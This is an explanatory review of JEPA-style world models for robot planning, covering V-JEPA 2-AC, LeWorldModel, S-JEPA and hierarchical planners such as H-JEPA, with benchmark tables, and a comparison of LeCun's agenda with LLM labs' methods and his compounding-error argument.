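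Assran and colleagues then tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, without collecting any training data there. The experiment is good evidence that the model transfers to new rooms and objects, but not that it transfers to new kinds of robot, because Droid was also recorded with Franka arms.

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems, both trained further on the Droid dataset. Octo is a policy that chooses actions directly from images, and it had already been trained on more than a million robot recordings. Cosmos is Nvidia's video generator, which they used as a world model with the same kind of planner. All three systems received goal images. Two laboratories each made ten attempts per task, but only the second tested Cosmos.

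| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs (%) | Octo, both labs (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab (%) | Cosmos, second lab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 | 60 | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 | 70 | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

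V-JEPA 2-AC did at least as well as its rivals on every task, and much better on most tasks involving the cup. But the number of attempts was small, and the arm completed the full pick-and-place task with a cup more often than it managed the grasp alone, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points mean little. V-JEPA 2-AC still failed to grasp a box three times out of four.

Planning one action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos on the same graphics processor, although V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many samples. Cosmos might have done better with an equal number, but each action would then have taken about 40 minutes. The result therefore supports LeCun's practical argument, that generating full video is a very expensive way to compare actions, more than it shows that Cosmos makes worse predictions. (Later systems of both rival kinds come up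 in a separate section.)

#### Goal images and short plans

The planner in this comparison looked only one action ahead. That is enough for reaching, where every good movement brings the camera image closer to the goal image. But to move a cup, the hand must first go to the cup, which may take the hand farther from its position in the goal image.

Assran and colleagues solved this by supplying three pictures for each pick-and-place attempt. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The system spent 4 steps working towards the first picture, 10 towards the second and 4 towards the third. At 16 seconds a step, moving one cup took almost five minutes of computation. A person also did the most important part of the planning by dividing the task into stages and producing a picture of each.

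A longer plan would reduce this work, but prediction errors build up with each step of a rollout, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the plan's length.

#### Where the camera stands

V-JEPA 2-AC's performance also depends on the camera's position. The robot's actions follow its own axes, so whether "ten centimetres along the *y* axis" moves the hand left, right or towards the lens depends on where the camera stands. The model isn't given the camera's position and has to infer it from a single image, which often doesn't show the robot's base.

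Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well, then used it for all the experiments. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but the success rates were therefore measured in a favourable set-up. In one reaching test that they plotted in detail, the action with the lowest cost pointed in the right direction but went only about half as far as it should have. Replanning can correct an error like this, but this takes extra steps.

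### LeWorldModel: a small model trained from pixels

LeWorldModel does without a large pretrained encoder. It learns its encoder (about 5 million weights) and predictor (about 10 million) together, from camera images and actions, by reducing

‖*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ − *s*ₜ₊₁‖² + *λ* × SIGReg

with *λ* = 0.1. PLDM, the only earlier JEPA of this kind in the comparison, has seven terms, and engineers have to balance six weights.

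LeWorldModel encodes each image as a single list of 192 numbers, while DINO-WM uses more than 75,000. Rollouts therefore take very little compute, and LeWorldModel finishes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Each plan covers five predicted steps of five robot actions each, and the system carries out all 25 actions before it observes the scene again. Since each attempt allows 50 actions, it makes at most two plans per attempt.

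On Push-T, LeWorldModel scored 96%, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM 78%. Each test had 50 problems, so LeWorldModel solved two more than DINO-WM. LeWorldModel also beat both on a simulated two-joint arm. It did slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, and worse than both on the easiest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg caused this last result, because it spreads the representations over 192 dimensions when the dot's position needs only two.

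LeWorldModel's main achievement is reaching DINO-WM's level with so little computation. The claim that it has only one setting to tune is less convincing, because its Push-T score also depends on the size of its predictor and on dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The score fell from 96% to 78% without dropout, the same as PLDM's. It fell to 87% with a larger predictor and 81% with a smaller one.

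#### What its representation contains

Maes and colleagues trained linear probes to recover physical quantities from each model's representation. The table gives the correlation between the recovered and true values, where 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the block in Push-T | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Angle of the block in Push-T | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
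| Position of the cube | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rotation of the robot's gripper | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Rotation of the cube | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

LeWorldModel represents positions very well, but a linear probe can recover almost nothing from its representations about how the gripper or the cube is rotated. More flexible probes did only slightly better. A planner that compares such representations can move a cube to the right place but has little information for rotating it correctly.

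*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this kind of omission "physical representation laziness". It proposes a fix close to LeCun's 2022 suggestion of also training the model to predict known physical quantities. The fix improved planning, particularly when training data were scarce, but it requires some of the labelling that self-supervised learning was supposed to avoid.

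In a surprise test like those for V-JEPA, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments when an object suddenly jumped to another place. A sudden change of colour had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. However, new colours made most of the model's plans fail in the brittleness benchmark described earlier.

### Which ingredients matter?

Terver, Yang and colleagues, including LeCun, studied this family of planners as a whole in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, the study concludes that the key is to combine action conditioning with prediction in representation space.

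A planner can't compare actions if the predictor ignores them, so the need for action conditioning is unsurprising. The other half of the conclusion is more informative, and two Push-T experiments support it. DINO-WM's success rate fell from 92% to 80% when Zhou and colleagues also trained its predictor to reconstruct the image. When Maes and colleagues made a similar change to LeWorldModel, its success rate fell from 96% to 86%. Both experiments use the same simple task, but they measure planning directly, unlike most comparisons between pixels and representations.

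### When the planner exploits the model's mistakes

A planner searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. A sequence can have a low predicted cost because it works or because the model mispredicts its outcome, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases.

In the number example, suppose the training data contained no action larger than 2, and the model wrongly predicts that an action of 6 moves the state by only 3. The plan (6, 0) then has a predicted cost of 0, so the system chooses it over the sound plan (1.5, 1.4), which has a predicted cost of 0.01. When the system carries out (6, 0), the state ends at 6. A more thorough search makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find such an error.

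This also helps explain why lower average prediction error doesn't reliably lead to better plans. Researchers usually measure the error on recorded behaviour, but the planner can choose actions that nobody in the recordings would have taken.

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) examined 68 failures of such planners. For each failure, it compared the plan CEM had chosen with one from a more restricted search, calculating the cost from each plan's actual outcome instead of the model's prediction. The restricted plan had the lower cost in 58 cases. The cost therefore ranked most of these plans correctly when given the true outcomes, and the error came from the model's predictions. Restricting the search turned 43 of the failures into successes.

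Some systems already limit their search for this reason. Assran and colleagues allowed V-JEPA 2-AC to move the hand at most about 13 centimetres per action, because larger movements were rare in its training data. Such limits are simple and seem to work, but they rule out any good plan that differs much from the recordings. *CriticJEPA* (2026) goes further in its subtitle, "World Models Are Better Critics Than Optimizers". On that view, a world model should be used to judge plans from another source, such as a trained policy, rather than to guide an open-ended search.

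### When distance misleads

Even with perfect predictions, a planner can fail if it chooses actions by how close the predicted representation is to the goal's. For example, a point may be pressed against a wall, with the goal just on the other side and the only door at the far end. The two positions look almost the same, so their representations are probably close. Moving towards the door increases the distance between them at first, so a planner that plans only a few steps ahead will leave the point where it is.

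Destrade and colleagues tried to solve this by training the encoder so that distance reflects how many steps the journey takes. They define the value of a state *s* for a goal *g* as

*V*(*s*, *g*) = −‖*E*(*s*) − *E*(*g*)‖

For each recorded step from *s* to *s*′ that starts away from the goal, training pushes *V*(*s*, *g*) towards

−1 + *γV*(*s*′, *g*)

where *γ*, slightly below 1, is a discount factor. If *γ* were exactly 1, a state three steps from the goal would get a value of −3 and so lie at a distance of 3. The point at the wall might need 40 steps to get through the door, so its representation should end up far from the goal's. The recordings contain random wandering, and most of the routes in them are needlessly long. The loss therefore penalizes values that are too low much more than values that are too high, which favours the shortest routes in the data.

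This value function serves much the same purpose as the trainable critic in LeCun's 2022 design. Destrade and colleagues also tried a version in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. This suits the physical world, where knocking a glass off a table takes fewer steps than restoring it.

| How the encoder learned | Wall, small steps (% success) | Wall, large steps (% success) | Maze (% success) |
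|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with variance and covariance terms | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Value | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value, distance depends on direction | 71 | 96 | 63 |
| The same, together with prediction | 61 | 85 | 43 |

The direction-dependent version performed best of the methods tested, but it worked well only when the encoder learned from the value loss alone and the predictor was added afterwards. Training on prediction at the same time lowered success in all three tests. This casts some doubt on JEPA's central idea, that learning to predict produces the representation a planner needs, although the tasks are tiny and the maze figures come from only 80 attempts.

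The method also has trouble with distant goals. Training samples few pairs of states that are far apart, and the discount gives those pairs nearly equal values. With *γ* = 0.9, for example, the values of states 50 and 51 steps from the goal would differ by only about 0.005. Destrade and colleagues add that the method is biased when the same action can have different results.

### A cost that comes from training

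Hu and colleagues, whose noise-removing predictor came up earlier, replaced the distance differently. Their model, S-JEPA, produced one of the strongest robot results of late 2026 for this kind of planner.

To score a plan, the program takes the goal's representation *g* and blurs it with random noise *ε*:

*g*′ = √*α* *g* + √(1 − *α*) *ε*

It then gives the predictor *g*′, the present scene *s*₀ and the proposed actions *a*, and measures how well the predictor recovers the goal:

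cost = average over *ε* of ‖*P*(*g*′, *s*₀, *a*) − *g*‖²

If the actions could plausibly lead to the goal, the predictor restores the blurred goal well and the cost is low. Otherwise, the predictor pulls it towards some other outcome and the cost is high. When *α* is close to 0, *g*′ is almost pure noise, so the predictor can only output the average of all possible futures, and the formula reduces to the ordinary distance. With less noise, the cost can be low even when the goal is only one of several possible outcomes. The planner adds the costs at two noise levels, and needs only one pass through the network for each candidate instead of a rollout.

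Hu and colleagues tested this on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm works with drawers, blocks and switches on a table. They compared S-JEPA with the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe, using the same V-JEPA 2 encoder, data, network design and training budget for both. S-JEPA succeeded on 46% of 1,011 tasks with goal images, compared with 27% for V-JEPA 2-AC. The new predictor accounted for five points of the gain, and scoring plans at lower noise levels accounted for the other 14. Lower noise added 22 points in the third of tasks with the most uncertain outcomes and four points in the third with the least uncertain, which is consistent with the theory.

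They then used a real six-joint arm. They trained the predictor on 29,500 Droid recordings and adapted it with 200 recordings from the arm. The arm attempted each of the five tasks 20 times.

| Task | Ordinary distance, goal image (% success) | S-JEPA, goal image (% success) | S-JEPA, typed instruction (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Push an object | 60 | 80 | 90 |
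| Drawer | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| Button | 45 | 75 | 90 |
| Pick up an object | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| All five tasks | 60 | 85 | 94 |

The typed instructions remove one of V-JEPA 2-AC's main inconveniences, which is that it needs a photograph of a result that doesn't exist yet. The network learned to generate a representation of a suitable end state from recordings with written descriptions. Using this representation worked better than using a real goal image, probably because a photograph also fixes details that the robot can't reproduce in the time available. When an operator typed four instructions one after another, the arm completed all four in 11 of 15 trials.

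S-JEPA took 1.2 seconds per planning call, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC on the same model of graphics processor. Much of the saving comes from searching 288 candidates instead of 8,000. The success rates of the two systems aren't comparable, because the arms and tasks differ and S-JEPA had practice data from the robot it controlled. But the comparison within the table is fair, and a gap of 25 attempts in 100 is too large to be due to chance.

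S-JEPA's success still depends on which cameras it has. In the CALVIN tests, it used a fixed camera and another on the gripper. Without the gripper camera, its success rate fell from 46% to 15%, and it succeeded only 3% of the time on tasks that required a grasp.

Even with the new cost, the planner can't plan further ahead than its predictor was trained to predict. Hu and colleagues took movements from human demonstrations and measured what share of alternative movements scored better. With a predictor trained to predict half a second ahead, the share was only 0.4% when the goal was half a second away, but it rose to 41% at one second and 53% at two seconds, which is no better than chance. The ordinary distance failed in the same way. Training the predictor to predict two seconds ahead cut the share to 1.7% for goals two seconds away and raised success on CALVIN from 46% to 57%.

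Two seconds is still very short for most household tasks, so other researchers make each prediction cover more time. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026), a single prediction covers a whole skill, such as stacking a block.

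## Can these models plan long tasks?

Most of the planners described so far are flat, meaning a single world model predicts one short step after another. Flat planning works badly on long tasks, and since 2022 LeCun has proposed replacing it with a hierarchy of models.

### Why flat planning breaks down

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one, so errors carry over. Suppose every step adds a new error *ε* and multiplies the existing error by *L*. After *n* steps the total error is

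*ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹)

With *L* = 1.1, this is about 6*ε* after 5 steps and 1,164*ε* after 50. With *L* = 0.9, the total never reaches 10*ε*, however many steps are predicted. A marble in a bowl behaves this way, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Errors are more likely to grow in pushing and grasping, where a few millimetres can determine whether a cup slides or tips over.

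The search also gets harder as plans get longer. If a robot can choose between 10 actions at each step, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences over 5 steps and 10⁵⁰ over 50. A planner that samples a few thousand sequences covers almost none of the 50-step sequences.

A flat planner can fail at even a fairly short task if the robot has to move away from the goal first. Zhang, Terver, LeCun and others tested this on a real Franka arm in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). Given only a picture of the final result, V-JEPA 2-AC failed in all 100 attempts to pick up a cup or a box and place it elsewhere. When the researchers added a picture of the grasp, the same model succeeded 80% of the time. Its predictions were therefore good enough for the task, but the planner needed an intermediate goal.

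### From a New York office to Paris

LeCun's favourite example is a traveller in a New York office who wants to go to Paris. At 20 motor commands a second, a 12-hour journey takes 864,000 commands. No planner could search over sequences of that length, and the traveller can't know in advance which taxi will stop or where people will stand in the lift.

A hierarchy divides the problem. Four levels with 30 steps each cover about the same time (30⁴ = 810,000), and the agent only has to plan the details of what it is about to do. The levels could look like this:

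| Level | What it represents | What it predicts | What it minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | City, time of day | The result of going to the airport or taking a flight | Distance from "in Paris" |
| Getting to the airport | Street, traffic, taxis | The result of leaving the building or taking a taxi | Distance from "at the airport" |
| Leaving the building | Corridors, doors, lift | The result of standing up or walking to the lift | Distance from "on the street" |
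| Movement | Joint angles, balance | The body's pose a fraction of a second later | Distance from "standing up" |

Each level's first predicted state becomes the goal of the level below. For example, if the lift is out of order, an agent planning a trip can take the stairs without changing the rest of its plan.

### H-JEPA

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), AMI's October paper, builds such a hierarchy and trains up to four levels together. The bottom level is LeWorldModel, and each of its predictions covers five simulation steps. Each higher level takes the representations from the level below as input and predicts twice as far ahead, so the fourth covers 40 steps. Another small network compresses the actions each prediction spans into four numbers, called a macro-action.

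With two levels, planning works as follows:

1. The upper level searches for macro-actions that bring its last predicted state close to the goal *g*, by minimizing ‖*ẑ*ₙ − *g*‖².
2. Its first predicted state, *ẑ*₁, becomes the subgoal.
3. The lower level searches for ordinary actions that minimize ‖*E*₂(*ŝ*) − *ẑ*₁‖². Here *ŝ* is the lower level's own prediction, and *E*₂ is the encoder that converts it into the upper level's representation.
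4. The system carries out ten simulation steps, takes a new image and plans again.

Because of *E*₂, the lower level only has to match what the upper level represents. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot moves through a maze, a probe could recover the robot's position at every level, but its leg pose became harder to recover at higher levels. Training had removed detail that was hard to predict over longer intervals, as LeCun had hoped.

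Higher levels did not drop detail in the manipulation tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly the fastest and slowest parts of each scene change. The ratio was between 3 and 13 where higher levels dropped detail, but below 2 for pushing a block, moving a cube and real robot recordings. A gripper and the object it holds move at similar speeds, so a hierarchy based on speed has little to separate.

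Planning improved in all four simulated environments, though not at every depth:

| Task | Typical length (steps) | Flat (% success) | Two levels (% success) | Three levels (% success) | Four levels (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 82 | 18 | 39 | 73 | 63 |
| Four rooms with a distracting dot | 75 | 41 | 81 | 96 | 80 |
| Move a cube | 20 | 32 | 47 | 60 | 55 |
| Push-T | 75 | 40 | 45 | 17 | 1 |

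The collapse on Push-T probably comes from a lack of long recordings. A four-level model needs training clips of at least 121 steps, and the average Push-T recording has 125. Companies with only short recordings of their machines could have the same problem.

The kind of recording used for training also matters. In a two-level AntMaze experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate was 67% when the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful walks. It fell to 2% when they swapped the two datasets.

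#### How much does each extra level help?

Li, Zhou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University retrained H-JEPA with the official settings for *WARP-JEPA* (2026). Using the original planner, the retrained model scored 45% on AntMaze with two levels of hierarchy, 59% with three and 62% with four. These results confirm that hierarchy helps, although the three-level score is well below the 73% in the original paper.

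They then replaced the gradient search with small networks that learn to propose plans, and used the unchanged world models to choose among the proposals. Success rose to 79%, 81% and 84%, and the time per attempt with two levels fell from 79 seconds to 6. With the better search, the third and fourth levels added little. The extra levels may therefore have helped in the original experiments partly by compensating for a weak search method.

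Li and colleagues found more evidence that planners exploit their models' mistakes. On Push-T, the gradient planner's plans had a typical predicted cost of 17, compared with 74 for the learned proposals and 215 for the actions of human experts. Yet the gradient planner succeeded slightly less often than the learned proposals (42% against 48%), though that gap could be due to chance.

### Hierarchy on a real robot

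The best evidence from physical robots comes from HWM, the two-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. Unlike H-JEPA, it uses one representation space for both levels. The upper model learned from robot recordings to predict across time gaps of varying length. It was less accurate than the step-by-step model up to about one second ahead, but more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds, where the step-by-step model had to chain many predictions.

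Given a single goal image, HWM placed the cup in 35 of 50 attempts and the box in 30 of 50. The flat planner never succeeded with either. HWM also opened or closed drawers in 25 of 35 attempts, compared with 10 of 35 for the flat planner. Each set of 50 attempts consisted of ten arrangements repeated five times, and most arrangements either always worked or always failed, so the success rates are less precise than 50 attempts would suggest. The advantage over flat planning is still clear.

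In simulation, hierarchy helped more on longer tasks. On Push-T, it raised success from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away and from 17% to 61% when the goal was 75 steps away. On the hardest mazes, it raised success from 44% to 83%. However, a flat model reached 63% on those mazes in the paper's separate comparison of model sizes, so the gain may be closer to 20 points than 39.

H-JEPA itself has not yet controlled a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues compared its planned arm movements with those of human operators in the Droid recordings, and plans made with two levels were closer to the operators' movements than plans made with one. They first had to add a loss that trains the model to infer the action between two states. Without it, the encoder represented the background, which hardly changes within a recording, but not the arm.

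### How long is the longest task?

| System | Setting | Length | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA | Real robot recordings, plans not carried out | 36 steps | 7 seconds |
| H-JEPA | Simulated AntMaze | 82 steps on average, 350 allowed | – |
| HWM | Simulated maze | Up to 485 steps allowed | – |
| Planner over learned skills | Simulated robot arm | 16 skills, or 4,096 motor commands | 205 seconds |

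On the real arm, HWM's upper level learned from segments of at most four seconds and plans two macro-actions ahead, so it can't plan much further than that. Zhu and colleagues' driving model, which is partly AMI's work, still uses flat planning. It predicts eight frames ahead and, at its best, ends an average of 2.8 metres from a goal about 20 metres away.

The longest task by far comes from Matoses Gimenez and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. Their world model predicts a whole skill at a time, and a separate policy, trained on demonstrations, turns the chosen skill into 256 motor commands over 12.8 seconds.

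Their simulated arm rearranges six blocks. The best version succeeded in at least 93% of tasks that needed up to six skills, or about 77 seconds of movement. Success rates fell from seven skills onwards and were close to zero beyond twelve, except that the system solved one 14-skill task, swapping the blocks of two towers, in 87% of trials. The run in the table took 16 skills because the arm had to correct two placements. A flat planner with the same kind of world model succeeded in moving a single block only 1% of the time.

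People supplied much of the structure, however. They divided the demonstrations into skills, labelled each one and wrote rules for which moves are possible. Removing the rules lowered success by 10 to 47 points. A version that learned its own codes for skills matched the labelled version on one-skill tasks, but its success rate was only half to three-quarters as high on tasks of two to five skills.

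On tasks of more than six skills, the search was the limiting factor. In one 14-skill task, the world model's scores clearly separated the best plan (7 to 20, where lower is better) from random plans (about 300). But the search discards partial plans that don't seem to approach the goal, even when a block must first be moved out of the way. Hierarchy makes plans shorter, but each level still needs a good measure of progress.

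### Learning actions from ordinary video

A world model for planning needs to know which action led from one frame to the next, and internet video doesn't include this information. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained a model to infer it. One network, *I*, receives two successive states and produces a latent action, *z*ₜ, which the predictor then uses:

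*z*ₜ = *I*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

If *z*ₜ contained the next state, prediction would be easy and the action useless. Garrido and colleagues therefore limited how much information *z*ₜ could hold by adding noise, pushing most of its numbers towards zero, or restricting it to a fixed set of codes. The fixed codes were poor at representing complex events such as a person entering a room.

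To check whether the latent actions were just copies of the next frame, the researchers spliced unrelated videos together. The prediction error at least doubled at the cuts, so the latent actions did not contain the whole next frame. The actions also transferred between scenes. A latent action inferred from a man walking left made a flying ball move left in the model's predictions.

For robot planning, a small controller trained on labelled Droid recordings translated real arm commands into latent actions. Three-step plans came about as close to the goal as those of V-JEPA 2-AC, though another JEPA planner did better. This is encouraging because the world model had learned only from ordinary video. But the test used recorded arm movements with simple goals, and the controller still needed labels. Longer training improved planning, but more video had no clear effect.

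Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *ReLAP* (2026) trains latent actions over a whole rollout, so they also work in sequence, and uses physical action labels only in its third stage. *CLAW* (2026) trains the latent actions and the world model together and keeps both for planning.

### Several possible futures

Latent actions also expose a difficulty with uncertainty. Garrido and colleagues point out that in an unpredictable environment the next state depends on the agent's action *a* and on outside events *z*:

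*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

A model trained on unlabelled video combines the agent's own actions and other changes in the scene into one latent action. A planner that searched over those latent actions directly could produce a plan that relies on someone opening the door for the robot. Garrido and colleagues avoid this in their robot test by searching over real arm commands.

H-JEPA handles uncertainty by leaving unpredictable details out of its higher levels. This works for irrelevant details such as a distracting dot, but not for a cancelled flight, which is hard to predict and matters a lot. The model's predictor also produces only one future for each sequence of actions.

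*VJEPA* (2026), a variational version of JEPA that is unrelated to Meta's V-JEPA, predicts a probability distribution over future representations. A planner could use this distribution to account for unlikely but harmful outcomes. But if the distribution is a single bell curve, it would still peak at 0 in the example of the ball on the ridge. The noise-removing predictor in S-JEPA can represent separate outcomes, and its results on a real arm are the best evidence so far that modelling uncertainty improves planning.

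### Memory

H-JEPA has no equivalent of the memory module in LeCun's 2022 design. When it plans, its predictor uses only the latest state, so the planner would have no record of a cup once someone had put it in a cupboard.

The record of past actions in *LeMémoire*, described earlier, is useful but much more limited than a memory of where things are or what happened yesterday. Other kinds of world model have a related gap. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 systems, most of them generative, let a user look up the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs.

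### What AMI has yet to demonstrate

Two of AMI's four aims, persistent memory and safety through guardrails, have not been publicly demonstrated. H-JEPA's planner has no guardrail cost, and Zhu and colleagues state that their driving planner does not explicitly optimize for safety. The other two aims, understanding the real world and planning, have been partly demonstrated, mostly in simulation or on short robot tasks. AMI has not publicly shown a hierarchical model of an industrial machine or a plan that covers even an hour.

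## How does the agenda differ from that of the LLM labs?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other leading LLM labs sell models that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. JEPA planners have completed only far shorter tasks. LeCun still thinks the LLM labs are taking the wrong approach, and his programme differs from theirs at nearly every stage.

| | LLM labs in late 2026 | AMI Labs and the JEPA programme |
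|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text and code, plus images, audio and video | Video, images and sensor readings, plus recordings of actions |
| What the model predicts | Mostly the next token | The representation of a hidden or future part of the input |
| How it produces an answer or action | Generates tokens one after another, often after a long stretch of written reasoning | Searches for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal |
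| Role of reinforcement learning | Central after pretraining | A correction for when plans fail |
| Compute to train one model | Thousands of processor-years | About seven processor-years for V-JEPA 2, a few hours for LeWorldModel |
| Results so far | Day-long software tasks, open problems in mathematics | Recognizing motion, robot-arm tasks lasting seconds or minutes |

The compute figure for LLMs is a rough estimate. Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 4,600 years on one A100 processor running at 40% of its top speed, and more than 600 times the compute used to train V-JEPA 2. Nobody has reported training a JEPA at a similar scale, so some of the difference in results may come from the difference in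 compute.

### How the LLM labs work now

LeCun usually describes an LLM as a system that learns from text to predict the next word. That describes only the first stage of how the labs build a model in 2026, and even that stage now uses more than text. A data summary for Google's open model Gemma 4, hosted by AIAL, an AI accountability group in Dublin, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video among the pretraining data. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* gives a similar list for a model that generates video. Google DeepMind (2026) offers Gemini Robotics ER 2, which takes text, images, video and audio as input and gives text answers to questions about physical scenes.

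After pretraining, the labs train the model with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer or runs each piece of code, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. People don't have to write example solutions. Models trained this way often write long passages of reasoning before they answer, where they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

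An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result, such as an error message, to the text the model reads before writing the next command.

LeCun advises other researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. He and two Meta researchers take a more balanced view in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026). They write that learning through action can discover truly novel solutions but often needs a huge number of attempts and a well-specified reward. Code and mathematics suit it unusually well because each attempt requires few resources and a computer can check the result. Clearing a dinner table suits it much less well because each attempt takes minutes and can break glasses.

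### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs compares their training data with what a small child sees. The figures on LeCun's Brown slides are:

- LLM: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- Child of four: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The child's data rate is based on two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. At 250 words a minute for nine hours a day, a person would need about 400,000 years to read the LLM's text. LeCun was still using the comparison in November 2026. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he concluded from it that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

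The arithmetic is right, but it treats all bytes as equal. By this count, an hour spent staring at a blank wall supplies as much data as an hour spent watching a football match. LeCun accepts that visual data is redundant but argues that it is also dense with information about how the world works, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reported from the RAISE conference. He has a point, because self-supervised learning depends on redundancy: a model can predict a hidden part of a video only if the rest contains some information about it. But redundancy also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

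LeCun's own research provides a better test of the argument. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it did only slightly better than guessing on the IntPhys 2 benchmark, where people were nearly always right. If the volume of visual data were the main thing separating LLMs from children, V-JEPA 2 should have done much better.

Children also handle objects, and evolution has prepared their brains to learn certain things. Dupoux and colleagues separate learning by observation (System A) from learning by action (System B) and propose a controller (System M) that switches between them. They would set the system's starting state with a process inspired by evolution. This explains what LLMs lack more convincingly than the byte count does, and most JEPAs lack the same things.

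Children born blind learn to speak, reason and find their way around without sight, which is another difficulty for LeCun's calculation because it rests entirely on visual data. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their example counts against his estimate more than against his view that experience of the physical world matters.

The LLM labs can also accept LeCun's conclusion about text and carry on, since they no longer train on text alone. LeCun replies that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text misses most of what makes the physical world work. He may be right, but this is an objection to the labs' prediction target, on which the evidence covered earlier is mixed, and it has nothing to do with how much data a child receives. Google, one of these labs, owns YouTube, where people upload 16,000 hours of video about every half an hour, according to LeCun's slides.

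### Compounding errors

LeCun's second argument is about how LLMs produce answers. They are autoregressive, which means that each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written. In posts that *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun lets *e* be the probability that any one token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, this is 0.37 for *n* = 100 and 0.00004 for *n* = 1,000. LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller, but argues that it can't eliminate the problem. He and his co-authors repeated the claim in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), writing that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

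Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula is algebraically correct but rests on problematic assumptions: the chance of an error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Under those assumptions, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the chance of an error per token is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%.

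LeCun conceded part of this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he called the independence of errors a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

#### Do all tokens matter equally?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. In a proof these might be the choice of method or a "not" in the wrong place, while most other tokens follow from grammar and context. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the formula becomes

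(1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e*_non, the error rate for ordinary tokens, falls towards zero as the context grows. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only those tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 91% of the time instead of 37%.

This helps less than it seems to, because if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, *k* grows in proportion to *n* and the chance of success still falls exponentially. It is 40% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.01% at 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that *k* grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. That is plausible for some tasks, since a long report may depend on a few decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

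#### Can the model recover?

Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent makes a much bigger difference. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off track, and an off-track answer has a 10% chance of recovering at each later token.

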